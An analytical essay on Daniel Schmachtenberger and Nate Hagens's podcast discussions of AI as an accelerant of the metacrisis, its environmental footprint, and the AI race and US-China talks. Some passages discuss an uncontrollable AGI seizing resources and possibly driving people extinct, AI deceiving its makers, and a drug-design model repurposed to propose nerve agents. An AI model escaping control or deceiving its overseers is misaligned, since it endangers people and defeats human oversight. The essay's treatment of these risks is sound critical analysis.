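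These slips don't affect his point about chess. He was less convincing when he went on to suggest that developers could define real military and economic situations as games and train AI to dominate those too. AlphaZero could practise so fast because chess has exact rules and every game has a clear result. A war has neither, and nobody can replay one millions of times to see what works.

He also said that GPT-3 had gained 100 million users in about six weeks. He meant ChatGPT, as the show notes make clear. The number usually comes from an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. That was a record, but Meta's Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, so fast adoption is weak evidence that a product will change the world.

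Schmachtenberger also made a mistake about OpenAI, which he described as a safety-minded non-profit that had become a public, for-profit corporation and a "wholly-owned subsidiary of Microsoft". In May 2023 a non-profit board still controlled OpenAI, whose commercial arm capped investors' returns. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but didn't own the company, and its stake after a reorganisation in 2025 was about 27%. Schmachtenberger was arguing that competition pulls even safety-minded founders into a race. The facts support that argument better than his version does, because OpenAI raced while a non-profit board was formally in charge. If Microsoft had owned OpenAI, its orders would have been enough to explain why OpenAI raced.

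### Why optimists get there first

Schmachtenberger had argued in Part 4 that companies that study harms properly lose out to those that don't, and he now explained how. Some companies that do the safety analysis conclude that there is no safe way to go ahead, and are left with knowledge they can't sell. Others find a safe way but have spent on analysis the money their rivals put into the product. The optimists launch first, attract the users and spend some of the revenue on lobbying for lenient rules. Limited liability protects directors personally if things go wrong. Since nobody can foresee every harm, companies can always say they couldn't have known, which he considers an excuse for not trying.

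Hagens suggested that this described the last 50 years of capitalism. Schmachtenberger said "forever".

Medicine is a large exception. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Since Congress tightened the law in 1962, companies have had to show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. The system still fails sometimes. The painkiller Vioxx, which The Consilience Project cites, may have killed tens of thousands of people. But a firm that skips the trials gains nothing, because it can't sell the drug. Governments can make caution profitable, but Schmachtenberger doubts that they will do so for AI, because each fears that its rivals won't regulate and will pull ahead.

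### Narrow goals as the cause of growth

Until this conversation, Hagens had treated the economy's need to grow as the root problem. Schmachtenberger corrected him: "Narrow goal achieving is the underlying generative dynamic." Growth is an unintended by-product of everyone pursuing their own ends, along with the money and energy that serve almost any end. For example, a country with a surplus has more options, including options for harming its rivals. The rivals feel less secure and build up a surplus of their own, and the first country responds.

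This account explains why communist states, which had no shareholders, did so much environmental damage.

It improves on Hagens's version, but narrow goals can't be the whole cause, because people have always had them and economies barely grew for most of the human past. Schmachtenberger himself said that the multipolar trap "really took off" when settlements outgrew about 150 people (Dunbar's number), the size up to which everyone can know everyone else and liars get caught. Fast growth came later still, with fossil fuels. So narrow goals lead to fast growth only when people also have strangers to compete with and energy to compete for, and Hagens's version accounts for the energy.

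### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni-use", in contrast to dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian applications. Computing can improve drones, medicines, propaganda and the chips that run more AI, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at biology. He argues that this is because human intelligence made all the other tools, and AI is that kind of intelligence turned into a tool. Anyone who develops it for one good purpose makes it easier for everyone else to pursue all their purposes.

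He mentioned that a system for discovering drugs could also find chemical weapons. Researchers demonstrated this in 2022 by reversing the scoring in a drug-design model so that it favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have to make and deliver the chemical.

Schmachtenberger then drew the episode's central distinction, starting with the risk from AGI beyond human control. Such a system would set its own goals and learn much faster than people, and nobody could switch it off. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources, and it might drive people extinct, as people have done to other animals. He thinks this could happen and counts it as one risk within the metacrisis, alongside engineered pandemics and ecological collapse.

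Militaries, states and firms will use AI that remains under human control for the goals they already have, and those goals drive the risks that make up the metacrisis. AI used this way is "an accelerant to all of them" rather than a separate risk. Perfectly obedient AI would therefore still be dangerous, and preventing AGI wouldn't remove the danger. Schmachtenberger's example was a mineral deposit that costs slightly too much to mine. AI makes the work more efficient, so the mine opens, and both the economy and the damage grow.

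Hagens asked why climate campaigners weren't discussing that AI could raise carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was then about 420 and rising by around 2.5 a year, so the rate of increase would have had to triple.

Schmachtenberger thought AI could help with fusion, batteries, crops that store more carbon, and cancer, and he said that the parent of a dying child wouldn't want to hear about slowing it down. If AI helps everyone do everything, it also helps people design vaccines and fix software before criminals break into it. "Accelerant" is the right word only if the harms grow faster than the protection. He has reasons to expect that, chiefly that the incentives favour haste, but he never compares how fast each would grow. Pursuing a narrow goal can also help others, as when a company sells a vaccine purely for profit and protects people who never buy it.

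Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the acceleration will be this direct. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They want a range of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected of them. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

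This is a good reply to the mining example, since a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to open and software can't do much about permits, roads or local opposition. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a criminal breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't need a regulator's approval. The same obstacles may therefore slow the benefits of AI more than some of its worst uses. That strengthens the case for resilience, but it also means Schmachtenberger could be wrong about the economy and right about weapons. The two sides are closer on institutions than they seem, since Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform.

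### The market as a superintelligence

Schmachtenberger thinks that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, people have been running an artificial intelligence for a long time. The market rewards some people for finding new ways to make money and others for exploiting those ways on a large scale, much as a program searches for solutions and then optimises the best. Moloch is the bad counterpart to the kindly god of Adam Smith's invisible hand. Schmachtenberger said that firms, states and the world economy together are "already a general autonomous super intelligence", with people in place of computer chips. A few minutes later he said that he and Hagens hadn't finished answering whether the market was one.

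The market doesn't fit his definition of a general intelligence very well. He had said that a general intelligence can work out how to achieve any goal, but nobody can give the market a goal and expect it to make a plan. It responds to what people with money will pay for. The comparison works better as a claim that people already live with a powerful optimiser that misses much of what they value. In that case, the history of regulation is useful evidence about AI, and it gives some reason for hope, since governments have outlawed slavery and most child labour, though both persist.

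Hagens kept returning to whether AI might help. Schmachtenberger considered the hope that AI could repair the market by tracking every externality. He said a system able to do that would in effect run the world, and nothing would check whoever controlled it, which would be a dystopia. If no group had such power, he argued, rivals would remain in their multipolar traps and head for catastrophe.

His third attractor has to avoid both bad futures. He wants AI to support new ways of deciding things together, as the printing press supported democracy, and he mentioned voting from home, digital identity and cryptographic proof of where information came from. It is hard to see how any of these would persuade two nuclear powers to trust each other. He also gives too little weight to the options between his two bad futures. A government can tax carbon without running the economy, and satellites already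 detect methane leaks that companies fail to report. Such measures correct only part of the damage, but they don't require a single global authority.

### Who could safely build AGI?

When Hagens asked whether anyone could program AI for wisdom, Schmachtenberger eventually answered that an AGI would inherit the goals of the group that built it, so the group would have to aim at "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". That rules out a company that wants profit or a state that wants an advantage over other states. He thought even a group with the right goal would only "possibly, possibly" succeed.

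Taken literally, this rules out everyone, because all life includes the malaria parasite, and no group can serve both the parasite and the child it infects. Anyone building AI also needs money, chips and a government's consent. Hagens raised the idea of small non-profits funded by donations, then pointed out that armies and corporations would outcompete them. Schmachtenberger agreed that "it doesn't look good".

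A sincere group would also be hard to recognise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises AGI that benefits all of humanity. Schmachtenberger had just described developers who tell themselves they are the ethical ones and so should win the race. His condition gives them another reason to think so.

Late in the episode he softened the condition, saying that people should try to serve the whole while knowing they will never do it properly. The condition is then a matter of degree, and he didn't say how much would be enough. It makes most sense as an argument against building AGI at all under present institutions, and he used it that way, calling for an agreement to slow down.

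Even so, Schmachtenberger puts too much weight on motives. Aircraft makers want profit, yet flying is extremely safe because investigators study every crash and regulators can ground a whole fleet. These outside checks provide much of the safety that he expects to come from the builder's goals. The comparison is limited because an AGI that escaped control might leave nobody to investigate what went wrong.

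His idea of wisdom is just as hard for engineers to use. He defined it as the difference between what the best set of measures recommends and what people should do, and engineers can't set that as a target. Developers train models on human judgements, but they usually convert these into a score and optimise it, which is what he warns against.

The Sabbath suggests a way round this, because neighbours can see whether work has stopped for the day without needing any measure of the good life. Rules for AI could work similarly, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a compulsory wait before release. Wisdom in Schmachtenberger's sense can set limits on optimisation even though it can't be the target.

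Near the end, Hagens said he owed Schmachtenberger an apology. Since they met, he had thought that limits to growth "dominated AI as a risk", and he hadn't understood until that day how AI could speed up everything else he worried about. He may have conceded too much. The energy decline he forecasts would also slow AI, which depends on electricity and on chips from some of the longest supply chains in the world, and neither man asked whether that decline would come before AI sped up the other risks.

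## AI's environmental effects and the race to build it, July 2024 to December 2026

In 2024 Hagens kept hearing at climate and energy conferences that AI would cut emissions. He doubted it and asked Schmachtenberger to record a half-hour monologue on the subject while he was travelling. Instead, they recorded a conversation of an hour and three-quarters on 27 June and published it as episode 132 on 17 July.

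On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that AI can certainly interpret large amounts of sensor data, for example to find leaks along a gas pipeline, and that it will bring small efficiency gains in many industries. He saw no good reason for confidence in the bigger hopes, such as fusion power, and thought even a working fusion plant in 2030 would come too late because building enough of them would take so long. He suggested that people believe the hopeful story partly because AI companies can outspend any environmental group, and partly because people who care about the climate are often depressed and would like something smarter to take over.

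He then described AI's environmental effects as three concentric circles. The inner circle is the energy and materials that data centres and their supply chains use. The middle one is the use of AI in mining, drilling and other polluting industries, where it makes extraction cheaper. The outer circle is the growth of the whole economy. Even growth in software and finance adds to the damage, because people spend the extra income on things that take energy to make. Schmachtenberger thought that most people looked only at the inner circle and that the other two mattered much more.

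### Data centres

Schmachtenberger said data centres used more energy than any country except the top 16, and more than Italy or Australia. That is roughly right for electricity, but Italy's total energy use, including petrol and gas heating, is several times that of data centres.

Data centres have grown quickly since then. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) put the growth of AI-focused centres at 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so all data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Their electricity use rose by some 70 TWh that year, about a twelfth of the global increase. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings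 were still the main sources of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November it projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity. Thomä and Caldecott, in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability* (2026), estimate that digital services will add less than 0.1°C to global warming, but warn that local pollution, water use and electricity costs may be serious.

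The local effects are easy to see in the United States, where developers tired of waiting for grid connections plan to burn gas on site. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 47 gigawatts of such projects. Many may never open, and the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Globally, though, Schmachtenberger was right that the inner circle isn't the main issue.

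### Drilling and mining

Oil companies use AI to read seismic surveys, steer drills and predict when equipment will fail. Schmachtenberger said that 92% of all oil companies had major contracts with AI companies to develop their fossil fuels. That claim is almost certainly wrong. The number probably comes from a survey by the consultancy EY, in which about 92% of oil and gas companies were either investing in AI or planning to within two years. That includes companies that had only planned to invest, and the investment might be in something unrelated to developing fossil fuels, such as payroll software.

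Even so, the effect could be large. In 2019 Microsoft said its technology could help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day in the Permian Basin by 2025. That is about 0.05% of world oil output, and burning it would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The world's data centres now cause roughly 175 million tonnes a year, so about two dozen contracts that each added that much oil would match their emissions.

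This calculation assumes that every extra barrel adds to the total the world burns. In practice, new supply lowers the price a little and some other producers cut back, so the true effect might be half as large. Microsoft's number was also a forecast. AI can also reduce the same industry's emissions. Abu Dhabi's national oil company credits AI with avoiding up to a million tonnes over two years. A world total is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish how much AI has added to their output, but the example supports Schmachtenberger's view that people should look beyond the data centre.

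Mining is less clear-cut. KoBold Metals, which uses AI to search for minerals, is developing a large copper deposit in Zambia. The mine will damage land, as he would expect, but the copper could go into power lines and electric cars that replace oil.

### A larger economy

For the outer circle, Schmachtenberger relied on Garrett's relation between wealth and energy use. He argued that more dollars mean more demand for energy, even if the dollars come from software.

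The IEA modelled this and found a much weaker link. It estimates that economic growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Most of that economic growth would come in knowledge-based services in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy. But the agency also thinks known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers use, if companies adopt them widely.

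Before rebound, the saving looks big enough to cancel much of the growth. At the average rebound of about 60% that Brockway and Sorrell found, a 3% saving shrinks to 1.2%. AI's net effect then ranges from almost nothing to an increase of nearly 3%, plus whatever the data centres use. This estimate counts some growth twice, because rebound includes it. AI is therefore more likely to raise energy use than to lower it, but probably by a few per cent, whereas Hagens had predicted a "giant backfire".

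Estimates for emissions look more hopeful. In 2025 the IEA calculated that wide use of existing AI tools could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in electricity, food and transport. Both estimates depend on people using AI in the right places. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that this has been slow to happen, with less than half of world energy demand covered by any policy that promotes AI in the energy sector.

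None of this comes close to Hagens's suggestion in May 2023 that AI could push atmospheric carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level rose by 3.5 parts per million between 2023 and 2024, the largest annual increase since modern measurements began, and reached about 424. Even at that rate, it wouldn't reach 500 until the mid-2040s. The 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035 would add about 0.02 parts per million.

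### Cheaper AI and more chips

Demand for AI has clearly grown faster than its price has fallen. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Yet the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua (2026) in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Twice the spending at a thirteenth of the price would buy 26 times as much AI of constant quality, though this is a crude calculation because Nvidia's customers are buying chips for years of future use.

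This doesn't prove backfire in energy use, where extra use exceeds the saving. Nvidia's revenue measures sales rather than energy use, and it includes a large profit margin. Models have also improved, so some of the new demand would have come even if costs hadn't fallen. Proving backfire would require knowing how much energy people would have used if efficiency hadn't improved, which Hagens's figures since 1990 don't show either.

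The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. But people also want video, long chains of reasoning and agents that work on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Without the efficiency gains, most of these would cost too much to run, and companies would have built fewer data centres, so backfire within AI is likely. That backfire involves less than 2% of the world's electricity, and it doesn't show whether AI saves or wastes energy in the rest of the economy.

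### A megawatt for a megawatt

Schmachtenberger said that technology alone makes the environment worse "by a lot". In his view, efficiency helps only if a law stops people from using the savings to grow. He imagined an international agreement that would require someone to permanently shut down a megawatt of fossil power for every new megawatt of renewable power.

Hagens objected that this wouldn't work while people still wanted to use 19 terawatts. Schmachtenberger was pleased, because their discussion had now moved through all three of Harris's levels, from infrastructure (solar panels) to social structure (a law) to superstructure (what people want). He thinks a solution needs all three.

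Hagens's objection is even stronger if we take the rule literally. Over a year, solar panels produce about 15% of their maximum output, and a coal plant about half. A megawatt of solar would therefore supply less than a third as much electricity as the megawatt of coal it replaced, so a workable rule would have to count energy produced or carbon emitted.

Since 2005, the European Union has had a rule of the second kind, which caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lowers the cap over time. Those emissions have roughly halved, though some production moved abroad, where the cap doesn't apply. If a factory under the cap becomes more efficient, rebound can't push total emissions above the limit. The cap is good evidence for Schmachtenberger's point about law, but weaker evidence that culture has to change as well, because Europeans didn't give up on economic growth first.

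His claim that climate action so far had not even slowed the use of fossil fuels was weaker. He inferred this from the continued rise in fossil fuel use, and even wondered whether the world might have been better off without dams and nuclear plants. But fossil fuel use would probably have risen faster without them. The IEA estimated in 2019 that nuclear power had avoided more than 60 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over fifty years, nearly two years' worth of the world's energy emissions. In 2025 solar power contributed more to the growth in world energy supply than any other source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Gas came next, so clean energy is still mostly adding to fossil fuels, as both men say, but it is taking some of the growth that would otherwise have gone to them.

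### Would energy run short first?

Hagens introduced the episode by saying that he expected energy and other limits to take hold before Schmachtenberger's worst predictions came true, though he deferred to him on AI. Later he compared AI to a bigger straw in a milkshake, because it gets oil out faster without adding much to the total. He said output from existing wells falls by about 6.5% a year, so with the world using 100 million barrels a day, producers must add 6.5 million barrels of daily output every year to keep production level. Since AI also needs a lot of energy, he thought it might cause brownouts and finally get people to take peak oil seriously.

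Schmachtenberger expected AI to make known fuel deposits profitable and to locate new ones, perhaps under the Arctic and Antarctica as the ice melts. He said that running short of fuel and having enough "both suck." In a shortage, he thought, armies would keep their share while poor people went hungry, and with enough fuel the planet would keep heating.

That may be true for the climate, but the order matters a great deal for AI, because an early energy shortage would slow the race to build it. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and computer memory among the bottlenecks AI has met so far, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Unlike a depleted oil field, a turbine shortage can be fixed in a few years, because factories can make more. War in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies in 2026, but the IEA still forecast that electricity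 demand would grow by 3.6% that year, up from 3% in 2025.

Hagens is right that AI depends on physical things that people can't produce at will. But he expected depletion to be the limit on AI's growth, and there is little sign of that yet.

### The race

Schmachtenberger called the reasoning of AI developers the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he had ever seen. In his account, they believe AGI is inevitable because nobody can stop China or every other competitor from building it. They think it will probably turn out badly, but that whoever builds it first might control it, or at least merge with it through a brain implant. Each developer therefore concludes that he has to win. Schmachtenberger said that nobody ever says a rival is better qualified and goes to help.

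OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI has never announced that it was doing so, which tends to support his complaint.

But a developer who would love to win may still be right that a rival will carry on if he stops. To show that the race isn't inevitable, Schmachtenberger needs a way to stop it, and he proposed that the front-runner offer an agreement. A side with no chance of winning has to race for its own security, but the front-runner can say that it will probably win and would still prefer a real agreement, much as only the winner of a war is in a position to be generous. He said that leaders claim to have no choice because they would rather win than share power.

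History gives this idea mixed support. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. A leader's offer can look to the other side like a plan to stay ahead. The two countries did sign major limits on nuclear arms in 1972, when their forces were much more evenly matched. They also signed a ban on biological weapons that year, after the United States had given up its own programme, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. A country that is ahead is better placed to make an offer, but it still needs a way to check that the other side keeps its word.

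Schmachtenberger's better argument is that nobody can win the race, because if the first AGI escapes control, its builder loses along with everyone else. That would change the multipolar trap, which depends on a prize for those who keep going. Leaders who believed this would want to stop even if they trusted nobody, but many expect to keep AGI under control.

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine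 Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such promise in any written statement from the talks.

The talks produced no published binding limits on what either country may build, though they went further than Schmachtenberger might have expected from two governments that each hope to win. The outcome doesn't show whether he is right about motives, since two sincere governments that couldn't verify each other's promises might have got no further.

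### Who has to prove what?

Schmachtenberger also wants to reverse the burden of proof. If a technology might cause irreversible catastrophe, its makers should have to show it is safe before they go ahead. Governments usually wait for harm before they act, as they did with lead in petrol, and he doesn't think people would survive that approach with AI.

Hagens asked who would enforce this. AI companies could use the same principle to argue that nuclear war and ecological collapse are so close that not building AGI is the greater risk. Schmachtenberger replied with his argument about the front-runner, which leaves enforcement to the people Hagens was worried about.

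The principle also needs a standard of proof, because nobody can show that anything is perfectly safe. US nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and engineers estimate the odds from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody knows how to make a comparable estimate for an AI system that might deceive its makers. Under Schmachtenberger's rule, developers would have to wait until someone did. That is a reasonable demand if the risk is extinction, but caution can also do harm, which a wide-boundary view should count. Strict rules helped to make nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, and utilities burned more coal and gas as a result.

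Schmachtenberger didn't think the situation was hopeless. Hagens asked whether even 95% of the public would be like gnats to the people in charge, and Schmachtenberger answered, "Not yet. But very soon." He wanted lobbyists to change sides, journalists to investigate, and voters to press politicians to slow down.

### Hagens on AI in 2026

By early 2026 Hagens was making much of this case himself. In February he devoted a solo episode of The Great Simplification to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens admired Amodei's frankness about the dangers but pointed out that he had written almost nothing about the energy, water and materials such a country would consume.

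Hagens then asked what this intelligence was for. Amodei hoped for economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, which Hagens doubted was physically possible. Hagens cited Schmachtenberger's view that wisdom always involves restraint, and called for treaty-level coordination. He also argued that institutions matter more than the design of the models, since courts and regulators decide who pays when something goes wrong. His argument is a useful correction to Schmachtenberger's emphasis on the builder's goals.

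Hagens added a theory, which he admitted was partly speculation, that governments owe more than they can repay by normal means and so are betting on AI to produce enough growth to save them. If he is right, they have a reason to race even without a rival. His theory is a more modest version of his earlier claim about debt, because it requires only that politicians think they need growth.

In March Hagens interviewed Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, on The Great Simplification (2026). Harris said AI might bring growth of 15% a year, with most of the money going to a few companies. Hagens replied that the world's use of energy and materials would then double in less than five years. That assumes efficiency stops improving, but with the 1% yearly improvement he usually assumes, doubling would still take only a little over five years. His projection depends mainly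 on whether growth reaches 15%, and the IEA's estimate of a few per cent more energy demand is not based on growth anywhere near that rate.

Harris, like Schmachtenberger, blamed the race on the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, and said the United States had hardly tried diplomacy. He gave examples of rivals who had cooperated. The Americans and Soviets did work together against smallpox, but his other examples are weaker. India and Pakistan kept their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers through several wars, but India suspended it in 2025. Harris also said that Presidents Biden and Xi had signed an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they signed nothing. After their meeting in November 2024, each government published its own account saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

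Hagens still expected AI to hit limits early, predicting an "AI winter" within 18 months because share prices were too high and chipmakers would run short of tantalum, copper and other materials. Nvidia's revenue has kept rising since, but the 18 months don't end until September 2027. A slump looks more likely to come from financing problems than from material shortages, since the IEA says data-centre investment now exceeds what companies can fund themselves and depends on investor sentiment. Hagens expected the race to continue even after a crash, because the government was competing with China and would bail the companies out with more debt.
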